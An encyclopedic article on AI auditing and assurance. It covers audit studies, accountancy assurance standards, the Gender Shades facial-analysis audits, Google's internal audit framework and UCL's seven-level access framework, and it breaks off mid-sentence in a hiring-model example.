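# AI auditing and assurance: early research and its influence on UK and OECD policy

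## What it means to audit or assure an AI system

AI auditing is the structured examination of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. AI assurance is the wider work of giving other people evidence that a system deserves their trust. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system, and lists audits among its techniques. The systems range from software that ranks job applicants or classifies faces to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Academics and journalists carried out most of the early published audits, usually without the companies' cooperation. Regulators, professional-services firms and developers have since taken up the practice. New York City now requires one kind of audit for hiring software.

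The word "audit" came to AI from two sources with different meanings, and this still causes misunderstandings. *Examining the Black Box*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, produced with the charity DataKind UK in 2020, distinguishes the two. Computer scientists tend to mean a narrow test of one hypothesis about a system, modelled on social-science experiments on discrimination. In ordinary speech, an audit is a broad check that an organisation follows the rules, like the yearly audit of a company's accounts.

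### The experiment and the inspection

In social science, an audit study is a field experiment that looks for discrimination. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Some researchers send matched pairs of actors to apply for the same flat or job. Others send written applications from fictitious applicants, in what is called a correspondence study. Written applications are easier to control because researchers can change only the name on a résumé, whereas two actors always differ in more than their race and usually know what the study is about.

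The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They took first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing those far more common among either white or African-American babies. They then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped any that failed this check. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which résumé in each pair carried an African-American-sounding name.

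The researchers sent 4,870 résumés. Those with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with African-American-sounding names. Because the researchers had assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the gap. It was about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more, raising their callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent, compared with an increase from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent for those with African-American-sounding names.

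The study gives a clear answer to a narrow question. Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out that callbacks don't measure job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work. The result describes a labour market, but the data could not show whether any particular employer discriminated, because about 83 per cent of the advertisements produced no callbacks and the researchers sent at most four applications to each.

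Ten years later, *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar studies of internet platforms. It began with SABRE, the flight-reservation system that American Airlines ran and that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American had arranged the display to favour its own flights, and in 1984, after antitrust investigations, US regulators ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Search engines and video sites faced no comparable order, so researchers would have to study them from outside.

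A housing study samples many landlords, none of whom matters much individually, while an online algorithm audit usually targets one company. This is partly because each platform needs its own testing software and partly because a single search engine may hold almost the whole market. Sandvig and colleagues compared such audits to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry, and they expected companies to fight back.

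They set out five designs:

- **Code audit.** Researchers read the algorithm itself. Companies treat their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Reading it may also reveal little, because harmful behaviour can come from the combination of code and data, with no single line to blame.
- **Noninvasive user audit.** Researchers ask users what they saw, or collect their search results with consent. The platform has nothing to object to, but without random assignment it is hard to tell what caused a difference, and people misremember.
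- **Scraping audit.** A program sends the platform repeated queries and records the answers. This too lacks randomisation.
- **Sock puppet audit.** Programs pose as users who differ in a chosen trait. Of the five, this is the closest relative of the correspondence study.
- **Crowdsourced or collaborative audit.** Paid or volunteer human testers take the place of the programs.

Scraping and sock puppets carried a legal risk in the United States, where breaking a website's terms of service could count as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This was a major reason Sandvig and colleagues favoured human testers. The risk had eased by 2020, when the Ada Lovelace Institute cited district-court rulings that testing algorithms for discrimination did not violate the Act, even when it breached a site's terms.

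In a financial audit, an independent accountant examines the managers' statements and reports on them to shareholders, who own the company but cannot go through its books themselves. British law made directors issue audited statements to investors as early as 1844. A financial audit can hardly begin until the company opens its records, whereas a correspondence study fails if its targets find out about it. The audit ends in a formal opinion on which outsiders can rely. AI assurance takes its structure mostly from the financial audit.

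### Five elements, and a lender

The accountancy profession's general standard for assurance work outside the financial accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough good evidence to express a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in how well something meets given criteria. The accompanying framework lists five elements of such an engagement. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) applied them to AI in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021).

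In a hypothetical example, a lender wants to buy a credit-scoring model, which estimates from a loan application how likely the applicant is to repay. The vendor promises that the model is accurate and treats men and women alike. The lender cannot judge either promise, so it asks for assurance.

| Element | Meaning in accountancy | The lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties | A practitioner who examines, a responsible party who answers for the thing examined, and users who rely on the result | An audit firm, the vendor, and the lender |
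| Subject matter | Something identifiable that people can measure consistently | One version of the model, for personal loans in one country |
| Suitable criteria | The benchmarks for the measurement | Predicted and actual default rates within two percentage points; approval rates for men and women within a fixed margin |
| Evidence | Sufficient in quantity, appropriate in quality | Past applications, test runs of the model, the vendor's records |
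| Conclusion | A written report of the result | A statement of whether the model meets the criteria |

Assurance depends mainly on the criteria used to judge the system. "The model is fair" is not a suitable criterion, because the IAASB rules out vague expectations as benchmarks. Suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and two competent practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances should reach reasonably similar results. The UK government makes the same point about technical standards in its guidance: "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

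Plentiful evidence can still be of poor quality. The lender may hold a million repayment records, but they cover only people whose applications it accepted. More records of the same kind will not show how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

The practitioner's conclusion can provide either *reasonable assurance* or *limited assurance*. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. A lender who skims the report could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

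### Who does the assessing

The three parties in the table are roles, and one organisation can hold two of them. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that management can be responsible for an operation while the board of the same company relies on the report. The terms first-, second- and third-party assessment describe the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed, not these three roles.

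The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define three types of assessment in *Conformity assessment* (2020). If a vendor tests its own model, or hires a consultant who works under its control, the assessment is first-party. If a lender that uses the model tests it, the assessment is second-party, because the lender has an interest as a user. ISO and IEC also place some regulators in this group, as representatives of users. A third-party assessor has no user interest and is independent of the vendor, meaning free from its control or authority. The definition does not cover who pays, so a firm paid by the vendor might still count as a third party, even if the fee makes it less rigorous than it should be.

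People disagree about whether an audit has to be independent. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define an audit as independent, yet they also describe internal audits by a developer's own staff. They write that outsiders find these internal audits less credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. The UK government's 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* also counts developers among those who can conduct assurance.

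### Audits and their neighbours

The lender might also encounter several other activities closely related to auditing. An *impact assessment* examines in advance whom the model could affect and how badly. It relies on judgement because the effects have not happened yet. *Performance testing* runs the model and compares the results with a target fixed beforehand. An *audit* may draw on both, but it collects evidence to determine how far the model, or the vendor's way of working, meets specified requirements. *Certification* is an independent body's attestation that a product, process, organisation or person has met a standard. *Accreditation* is an authoritative body's formal recognition that a certifier is competent to do its work. The lender could therefore ask to see a certificate for the model and find out who accredited the certifier.

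The 2020 typology from the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK divides the field by purpose and timing. It splits "algorithm audit" into the *bias audit*, a targeted test of a system already in use, and the *regulatory inspection*, a broad check of compliance that needs either legal powers or the operator's cooperation. It splits "algorithmic impact assessment" into the *algorithmic risk assessment*, which a system's creators or buyers carry out before launch, and the *algorithmic impact evaluation*, which studies the system's effects on people after launch. At the time, only the bias audit had a fairly established method for algorithms. Regulators had no developed method of inspection, and in a follow-up the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) looked for techniques they could borrow from academia, industry and civil society. The CDEI's 2021 roadmap ordered a longer list of techniques from qualitative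 judgement to mathematical proof.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can put inputs into a system and study the outputs. The lender's auditor could submit pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with names. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the system's internal workings. Access can also fall between the two, and researchers at University College London distinguish seven levels.

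*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its learned numerical parameters and the ability to train it further. Access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results is a separate category, which the paper calls "outside-the-box" access. Other writers use "white-box" more loosely, to cover data and design as well.

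Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests partly because a system can receive so many different inputs that an auditor can try only a few, so rare failures go unnoticed. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, seems more favourable to black-box access. It notes that an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly, and that the answers show how that particular system behaves, whatever is inside it. But it defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues wanting more. Sandvig and colleagues' doubts about reading code also suggest that inner access is most useful to an auditor who can run the system as well.

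### A sound audit of very little

Suppose the lender's auditor has full access, plenty of data and no conflict of interest. The vendor has agreed to two fairness criteria: equal approval rates for men and women, and for applicants under and over forty. The auditor runs 400 applications through the model, 100 from each combination of sex and age. The model approves 60 of the younger men, 40 of the older men, 40 of the younger women and 60 of the older women. The approval rate is 50 per cent for men, for women and for each age group. The model passes and the auditor has made no mistake, even though younger women are approved at only two-thirds the rate of younger men.

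Real audits have the same weakness as this artificial example. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a system that shows no gender difference in a bias audit may still discriminate in other ways or cause other harms. Equal approval rates are also only one measure of fairness. The lender could instead compare how often the model rejects men and women who would have repaid, and a model that does well on one measure may do badly on the other. Choosing between them requires a judgment about what matters, and an auditor who is given the criteria does not make that judgment. A company can exploit this to look trustworthy by commissioning a weak or selective audit, a practice known as audit-washing.

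Accountancy's rules partly guard against criteria that are too narrow. Under the IAASB's framework, criteria are complete only if they omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions, and users must be able to find out what the criteria were. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject, the practitioner can still report on that aspect, but may need to make clear that the report does not cover the whole subject. AI auditing had no widely adopted norms of its own as of January 2024, according to Casper and colleagues. They wanted auditors at least to disclose their methods and the access they had.

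## Two early models: the facial-analysis audits and Google's internal audit framework

Before governments took up the subject, researchers developed two ways to audit an AI system. Outsiders could test products already on sale and name the companies in the published results, or a company's own employees could examine a product before its launch. Under the ISO and IEC definitions, the first is a third-party assessment and the second is a first-party assessment. The computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji played a large part in both.

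### Three products and 1,270 faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that labels the face in a photograph as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (under the name Face++) sold this software to developers as an online service that returns a label for each photograph they send. In written testimony for a US congressional hearing, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019), Joy Buolamwini recalled that she was drawn to the subject when a face-analysis program failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

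The test photographs then in use could hide this kind of failure. A US government agency released one set, IJB-A, in 2015 and meant it to be geographically diverse, but 79.6 per cent of the people in it had lighter skin and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. A program could mislabel all of those women and still achieve above 95 per cent accuracy overall.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with a high share of women, in countries where either most people have dark skin or most have light skin. Parliamentarians are also public figures, and governments post their portraits under permissive licences.

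"Gender Shades" sorted faces by skin type rather than race because skin varies widely within a racial category and racial categories differ between countries. Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. A dermatologist decided the final labels. Types I to III were grouped as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, which reduced the effect of labels that were one step off. The annotators labelled gender using names, titles and appearance.

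In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through the three services and compared the answers with their labels.

| Wrong labels, per cent | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

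(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it a share of the faces that *received* a given label. But the group figures add up to the totals only as shares of the faces that *belong* to each group, so that must be what they are.)

A vendor could have advertised any of these products as about 90 per cent accurate. Splitting the results by gender alone would have helped only a little. Microsoft's error rate for all women was 10.7 per cent, which was far from the rate for either lighter-skinned or darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the portraits but about 61 to 72 per cent of the errors, depending on the product. Buolamwini told Congress that error rates reached 47 per cent for women with the skin types associated with blackness, on a task where guessing would be wrong half the time.

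Bertrand and Mullainathan could assign names to résumés at random, but researchers can't assign skin type to faces that way, so the gap might have come from something else that went with darker skin in these photographs. Picture quality was an obvious candidate, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the parliament had the widest range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8 per cent for Microsoft, 36.0 for Face++ and 33.1 for IBM, and none of the three products mislabelled any lighter-skinned women. Only about 27 of the South African portraits showed lighter-skinned women, so the zeros deserve some caution, but differences between the countries' photographs clearly don't explain the whole gap.

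They could not identify the cause. The software may handle dark skin badly, or it may have been trained on too few examples of certain facial shapes or of certain ways of presenting as a woman. The companies had not disclosed their training data.

### Naming the companies, then testing again

The auditors warned the three companies before telling the public, much as security researchers usually do when they find a flaw in a program. They sent the companies a version of the paper without company names on 19 December 2017. The named version came out in February 2018 and was covered in *The New York Times*. IBM released a new version of its service after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

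For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the small face-recognition firm Kairos. The table below gives the gap in error rates between each product's worst-served and best-served groups.

| Gap in percentage points | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
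| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

The three named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in every product. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5 per cent, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

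Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group for judging whether naming a company makes it fix its product, because nobody had tested them in 2017. In August 2018 Amazon's product was about as bad for darker-skinned women as IBM's and Megvii's had been fifteen months earlier. It may not have improved in that time, or it may have started out far worse and improved as quickly as theirs did. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they could not conclude how quickly the unnamed companies had improved.

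The two groups of companies differed in other ways. The researchers had picked Amazon because it was promoting its product to police forces, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study. Since Kairos already knew about the criticism, its results are evidence about whether an audit must name a company, but hardly any evidence about whether hearing of the problem is enough.

The named companies' responses are better evidence. Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and IBM's came within weeks of the audit. The largest gains were for the group the audit had singled out, but that group also had the most errors to remove, so a general improvement in the technology might have produced a similar pattern. The audit probably caused the updates, or at least hastened them, but the study cannot separate the effect of being named from the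 effects of press coverage or competition among the three firms.

A second doubt is whether the products improved for people in general or mainly on these portraits. The researchers had not shared the benchmark with anyone between the two tests, but their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild it from the parliaments' websites. IBM ran its own replica of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. The difference arose largely because IBM counted only labels with a confidence score above 99 per cent, while the auditors counted the highest-scoring label whatever its score. A high threshold removes many mistakes, but it also leaves some people unclassified, and the error rate doesn't show how many.

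### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the 2019 results at once. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, called the study misleading. (Rekognition is Amazon's face-analysis product.)

Wood's main complaint was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which can guess a person's gender, rather than facial recognition, which police use to match one face with others. He wrote that the two rely on completely different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the newspaper coverage.

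About two dozen AI researchers answered in an open letter, which VentureBeat reported. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Timnit Gebru, the co-author of the first audit. The researchers wrote that many in the field regard facial recognition and facial analysis as closely related, that developers can use recognition datasets to train analysis models, and that bias in one is therefore a reason to worry about the other. Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

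Wood was right that an error rate for gender labels is not an error rate for identification, and some of the coverage confused the two. The NIST results suggest that the researchers were still right to worry about the industry, but the results don't show how well Amazon's own recognition product worked.

Wood also objected that the study did not state a confidence threshold, and said that Amazon told police to use 99 per cent. Buolamwini replied, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, that a system can be confident and wrong, and that users often keep the default settings. A sheriff's office that used Rekognition had told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said that it used the software only for leads and that officers made the decisions. Auditors evidently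 cannot rely on a vendor's guidance to learn how customers use a product.

Finally, Wood wrote that the researchers had used a version from before a November 2018 update, and that AWS's own test of the new version showed no significant difference in gender accuracy across six ethnic groups, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each. Buolamwini replied that customers may still be running older versions, and that Amazon had published too little about its test images for anyone to assess the result. Amazon also sorted people by ethnicity, whereas *Gender Shades* sorted them by skin type, and an ethnic group can include a wide range of skin types. Both results could be correct if Amazon's African-American sample contained few people with very dark skin, but outsiders cannot check this without the images.

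### What became of the facial-analysis audits

In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its software until Congress regulated the technology. Campaigners and members of Congress had been citing the audits for two years by then, but the timing suggests the protests mattered more.

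*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) repeated this kind of test on Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ with a dataset centred on the Global South. Microsoft's product identified gender correctly in 98.22 per cent of the unaltered photographs. Disparities remained, from nearly 3 per cent for Microsoft to nearly 10 per cent for Face++ on pictures of cricketers from the Global North. The commercial products' results were also unstable across altered versions of the photographs.

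Other critics have criticized the criterion itself. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) draws on a 2019 study in which commercial services performed consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. Buolamwini and Gebru used the labels "male" and "female" because the products did, and wrote that such labels do not address transgender identities. A product with a perfect score on their benchmark would still misclassify people whom neither label fits.

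The auditors became more cautious. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warned that a well-meant audit of facial processing can harm the people it is supposed to protect. For example, IBM responded to *Gender Shades* by assembling a more varied dataset of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this use of their faces.

Researchers have since applied the approach to image generators. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measures gender and skin-tone bias in generators from Google and OpenAI and cites the two early audits as precedents.

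### Auditing before the launch

All this testing began after the products were on sale, when they might already have done harm. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies audit their own systems during development, early enough to abandon a project if necessary. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium. The paper uses invented examples and does not describe an audit of any Google product.

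"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" borrows from industries with a longer record of checking their own work. Aerospace engineers use *failure modes and effects analysis*, listing the ways a design could fail and working out the consequences before anyone builds it. US law requires makers of medical devices to keep a *design history file*, which documents each step of development. The paper's framework combines these with accountancy's practice of giving internal auditors free access to records and staff. It is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

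In the Google paper's example, a consultancy called Company X has adopted five principles: transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Another wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

*Scoping* sets the audit's purpose. The product team supplies the product requirements and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers who might be harmed and how badly. They barely examine the software at this stage. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems at this point to be an annoyed customer, while the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

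In the *mapping* stage, the auditors find out who built what. They map the people involved, draw up an overview of the system, interview the engineers, and write up what they learn. They also start the failure analysis, which shows that the photo booth will tend to fail people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, and people from cultures where it isn't customary to smile for a formal picture.

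During *artifact collection*, the auditors work through a checklist of the documents that should exist by this stage and ask for any that are missing. The two most important are the *model card*, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and the *datasheet*, which describes the data and how it was collected. The smile detector's model card reveals a risk that people will treat a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet for CelebA, the collection of face photographs used to train the detector, shows that 77.8 per cent of the people pictured are 45 or younger.

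The datasheet example also almost certainly reverses two figures. It describes the people in CelebA as 85.8 per cent darker-skinned and 14.2 per cent lighter-skinned, but the table in Buolamwini's testimony, which reproduces figures from the same IBM report that the paper cites, has these the other way round. A team that used the paper's figures to decide which under-represented faces to add would have collected more pictures of light-skinned people.

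The *testing* stage produces test results and a risk chart. Auditors try to make the system fail, using inputs chosen from the failure analysis. For the booth, these might be pictures altered to confuse the smile detector. For the screening tool, they would be profiles of varied families, to check whether the model has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. In the chart, auditors rank each risk as high, medium or low according to its likelihood and severity. The booth turns out to work less well for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with Company X's principle of justice, and it handles images of faces, which raises a privacy concern.

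In the *reflection* stage, the auditors compare what they have found with the principles from the first stage. They complete the risk analysis and agree a plan with the engineers for fixing the problems. They then gather the records into a design history file and write a summary report. Happy-Go-Lucky might retrain its model on more varied faces and turn the smile trigger off by default. Company X could then approve the booth, but it might delay or cancel the screening tool.

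Reflection is also the least complete stage of the method. Raji and colleagues had no general answer to how close two groups' error rates must be before a product can pass. They hoped the field would develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Under the accountancy rules in the previous section, an auditor without such a threshold lacks a suitable criterion for that part of the work.

### The two models compared

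The outside auditors could see only the photographs they sent and the labels that came back. They could show that the products worked badly for darker-skinned women, but not why. Someone inside IBM could have counted the darker-skinned women in the training data, asked the engineers how they had chosen it, and delayed the launch. An inside auditor can also question whether a product should exist, as in the child-abuse example. But before a launch nobody can observe how customers will use the product, and their use can differ greatly from what the developer recommends, as it did at the sheriff's office that used no confidence threshold.

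Buolamwini and Gebru chose the products, the groups and the measure of error, and the companies had no say. Outside auditors usually depend on grants, however, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that funding may steer what they examine. It adds that most bias audits happen only once or twice, although companies keep changing their systems. The criteria in the internal model are the company's own principles, which the authors admit critics have called vague. Their method also starts only after somebody has decided that a system needs an audit, so a company could follow all five stages faithfully and never apply them to its most troubling product.

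The two kinds of audit also reach different people. Anyone could read the error rates in *Gender Shades*, and that publicity is probably a large part of why the companies reacted. Internal auditors report to the company's leadership and the product team. Raji and colleagues hoped that some of the documents would go to outside auditors or users, but their method doesn't require companies to release them. They also recognised that employees share an interest with the employer they are auditing, and that the audit could turn into reputation management. They presented internal audits as one check among several.

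At least one before-and-after measurement exists for external audits, though it has the weaknesses described above. The 2020 paper offers no comparable evidence for internal audits, only invented cases and the record of internal auditing in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, where regulators also inspect the work. The reversed CelebA figures show on a small scale why outside readers matter. Anyone can check them against Buolamwini's testimony because both documents are public, but outsiders might never have seen the same mistake in a real internal audit.

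## The University College London framework for auditing algorithms

The auditors who tested facial-analysis products could see only photographs and labels, while Google's framework gave internal auditors access to the company's records and staff. Many audits allow a level of access between these two. Researchers at University College London (UCL) tried to describe these intermediate levels, the risks an auditor should test for, and the steps that should follow. The main authors were Adriano Koshiyama, a computer scientist, Emre Kazim, a philosopher who had moved to the computer science department, and Philip Treleaven, a professor of computing.

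The framework appeared in three versions. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2021) released *Towards Algorithm Auditing*, a 31-page preprint with 20 authors. Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022) published a shorter version, *Algorithm Auditing*, in the magazine *Computer*. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) published a long version, with 22 authors, in the journal *Royal Society Open Science*. The co-authors' employers included Cisco, Unilever, the UK tax authority and the CDEI. Koshiyama and Treleaven had a research grant from Cisco.

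*Towards Algorithm Auditing* was written largely for companies worried about losing money and damaging their reputations. Its abstract cites Volkswagen's fines for cheating on emissions tests and the bankruptcy of the trading firm Knight Capital after a software glitch cost it about $450 million.

### Activities, stages and risks

The framework has four activities. *Development* is building and documenting a system, *assessment* is evaluating how it behaves, and *mitigation* is fixing the problems that the assessment found. *Assurance* is declaring that the system conforms to predetermined standards, practices or regulations. For example, auditors might find that a model for choosing which job applicants to interview recommends too few women. The developers would retrain it on more balanced data, and the auditors would test it again before anyone declared that it conforms. The declaration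 would cover only the standard used in the audit, so the model could still break a law that the audit left out.

This makes the auditor partly a consultant. Kazim, who founded the auditing company Holistic AI with Koshiyama, compared the process to a medical diagnosis in Behrens's *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*. His auditors look for problems, recommend remedies and, once the client has carried them out, call the system assured. But an auditor who recommended a remedy has a reason to find that it worked. Koshiyama and colleagues left open whether the same body should audit and certify a system.

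The authors split development into five stages and list things to examine at each one, for four kinds of risk that they call verticals.

| Stage | Explainability | Robustness | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the data and task | How people collected and labelled the data | Accuracy of the data | Balance between groups | Data protection impact assessment |
| Preparing the variables | A dictionary of variables | How developers constructed the variables | Fair representation of groups | Using no more data than necessary |
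| Selecting the model | Complexity of the model | Validation | Fairness constraints | Noise that hides individual records |
| Adjusting and reporting results | Tools that explain the results | Attempts to fool the model | Measures of bias | Attempts to reconstruct the training data |
| Deployment | Interface and documentation | Checks for changing conditions | Live monitoring of bias | Limits on users' queries |

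The table lists what an auditor can examine but doesn't define a pass. Some entries, such as fairness constraints, are features a developer might build in rather than tests. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest finding acceptable limits by consulting the business and its users and by looking at standards, regulations and common practice. In one example, a designer compares many versions of a model and accepts only the three where the gap between two groups' selection rates is at most 0.1 in either direction and the performance score is at least 0.53.

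Later accounts add a fifth vertical, *efficacy*, or how well the system does its job. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, published on the OECD's website, lists all five and replaces development with *triage*, an initial sorting of systems by risk. According to the OECD's catalogue entry for the company's software, *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform*, the five criteria are "derived from Koshiyama et al (2021)". The 2022 and 2024 papers treat accuracy as part of robustness, along with resistance to attack, fallback plans and reliability, so efficacy is mostly an existing item under a new heading. The change makes sense because a model can resist attacks and still perform poorly at its task, such as choosing staff.

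The verticals also interact. Koshiyama and colleagues describe how an explainability tool revealed a possible bias in a mortgage model that did not use applicants' sex as an input. When they split the model's results by sex, the applicant's income and the size of the loan mattered considerably more for women than for men. In another example, ranking the variables by importance let the designer cut them from 20 to 8, which made the model easier to explain and reduced the personal data it needed, but may also have made it easier to reverse-engineer.

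These overlaps are a good reason to audit several risks together, but the company's clients can choose to examine one vertical or several, according to an entry titled *Holistic AI* on the UK government's website. A sound audit of bias could therefore leave privacy risks unexamined.

### Seven levels of access

The best-known division of access is into black-box and white-box. Koshiyama and colleagues thought this too crude and proposed seven levels, which depend on how many parts of the system the auditor can see or control:

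- the inputs *x* that developers used to train and check the model, such as past job applications
- the trained model *f*, which turns an application into a prediction *f(x)*
- the true outcomes *y*, such as whether each applicant was in fact qualified
- the parameters *θ*, the numbers that the model learned in training
- the objective *L*, the formula that scored its errors during training.

| Level | What the auditor has | What the auditor can test | Suggested oversight |
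|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Information about how developers built the model, but no use of it | Checklists for every risk | Guidelines |
| 2. Model access ("black box") | Predictions for made-up inputs | Whether altered inputs fool the model or reveal bias; which variables matter; some privacy leaks | External audit or certification |
| 3. Input access | The real inputs as well | Selection rates by group; behaviour on realistic synthetic data; whether a person's record was in the training data | External audit |
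| 4. Outcome access ("grey box") | The true outcomes as well | Accuracy and error rates by group; whether conditions have changed since training; whether explanations are accurate | External audit |
| 5. Parameter control | The ability to change the parameters | Whether small changes upset the predictions, explanations or bias results; whether someone could copy the model's abilities | External audit |
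| 6. Learning goal | The objective, and so the ability to retrain the model | Behaviour under stress; what reducing bias costs in accuracy | Internal or external audit |
| 7. White box | Everything, including the type and design of the model | How developers chose, validated and secured the model | Internal audit |

Auditors can work more accurately and in more detail at each higher level, and the company can conceal less. A test from a higher level may still be possible at a lower one, but it requires more assumptions and is somewhat less accurate.

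The scale works well for a model that makes one kind of prediction from a table of data, but less well for some real audits. Buolamwini and Gebru had only Level 2 access, yet they measured error rates by group, which the table lists at Level 4, because they used their own photographs and knew the right answers. An auditor needs true outcomes to measure errors, but those outcomes don't always have to come from the company.

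Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, fit the scale even less well, because it doesn't separate access to a model from access to information about how it was made. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models with partly open details. Someone who downloads such a model can inspect and retrain it, which seems to match Level 6 or 7, but without the training data they don't even meet the definition of Level 3.

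### A hiring model at Levels 3 and 4

Suppose that 200 people apply for jobs through a hiring model, half from group A and half from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 40 | 30 |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 35 | 27 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 3 |

An auditor at Level 3 has the applications and the model's decisions, and can fill in only the first two rows. The model selected 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, so B looks disadvantaged. At Level 4 the auditor also learns who was qualified. The model selected 35 of the 50 qualified applicants in A (70 per cent) and 27 of the 30 in B (90 per cent), so qualified applicants in A did worse than those in B.

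The papers call the first comparison *equality of outcome* and the second *equality of opportunity*. For the second they suggest a measure that also counts unqualified applicants, the average odds difference:

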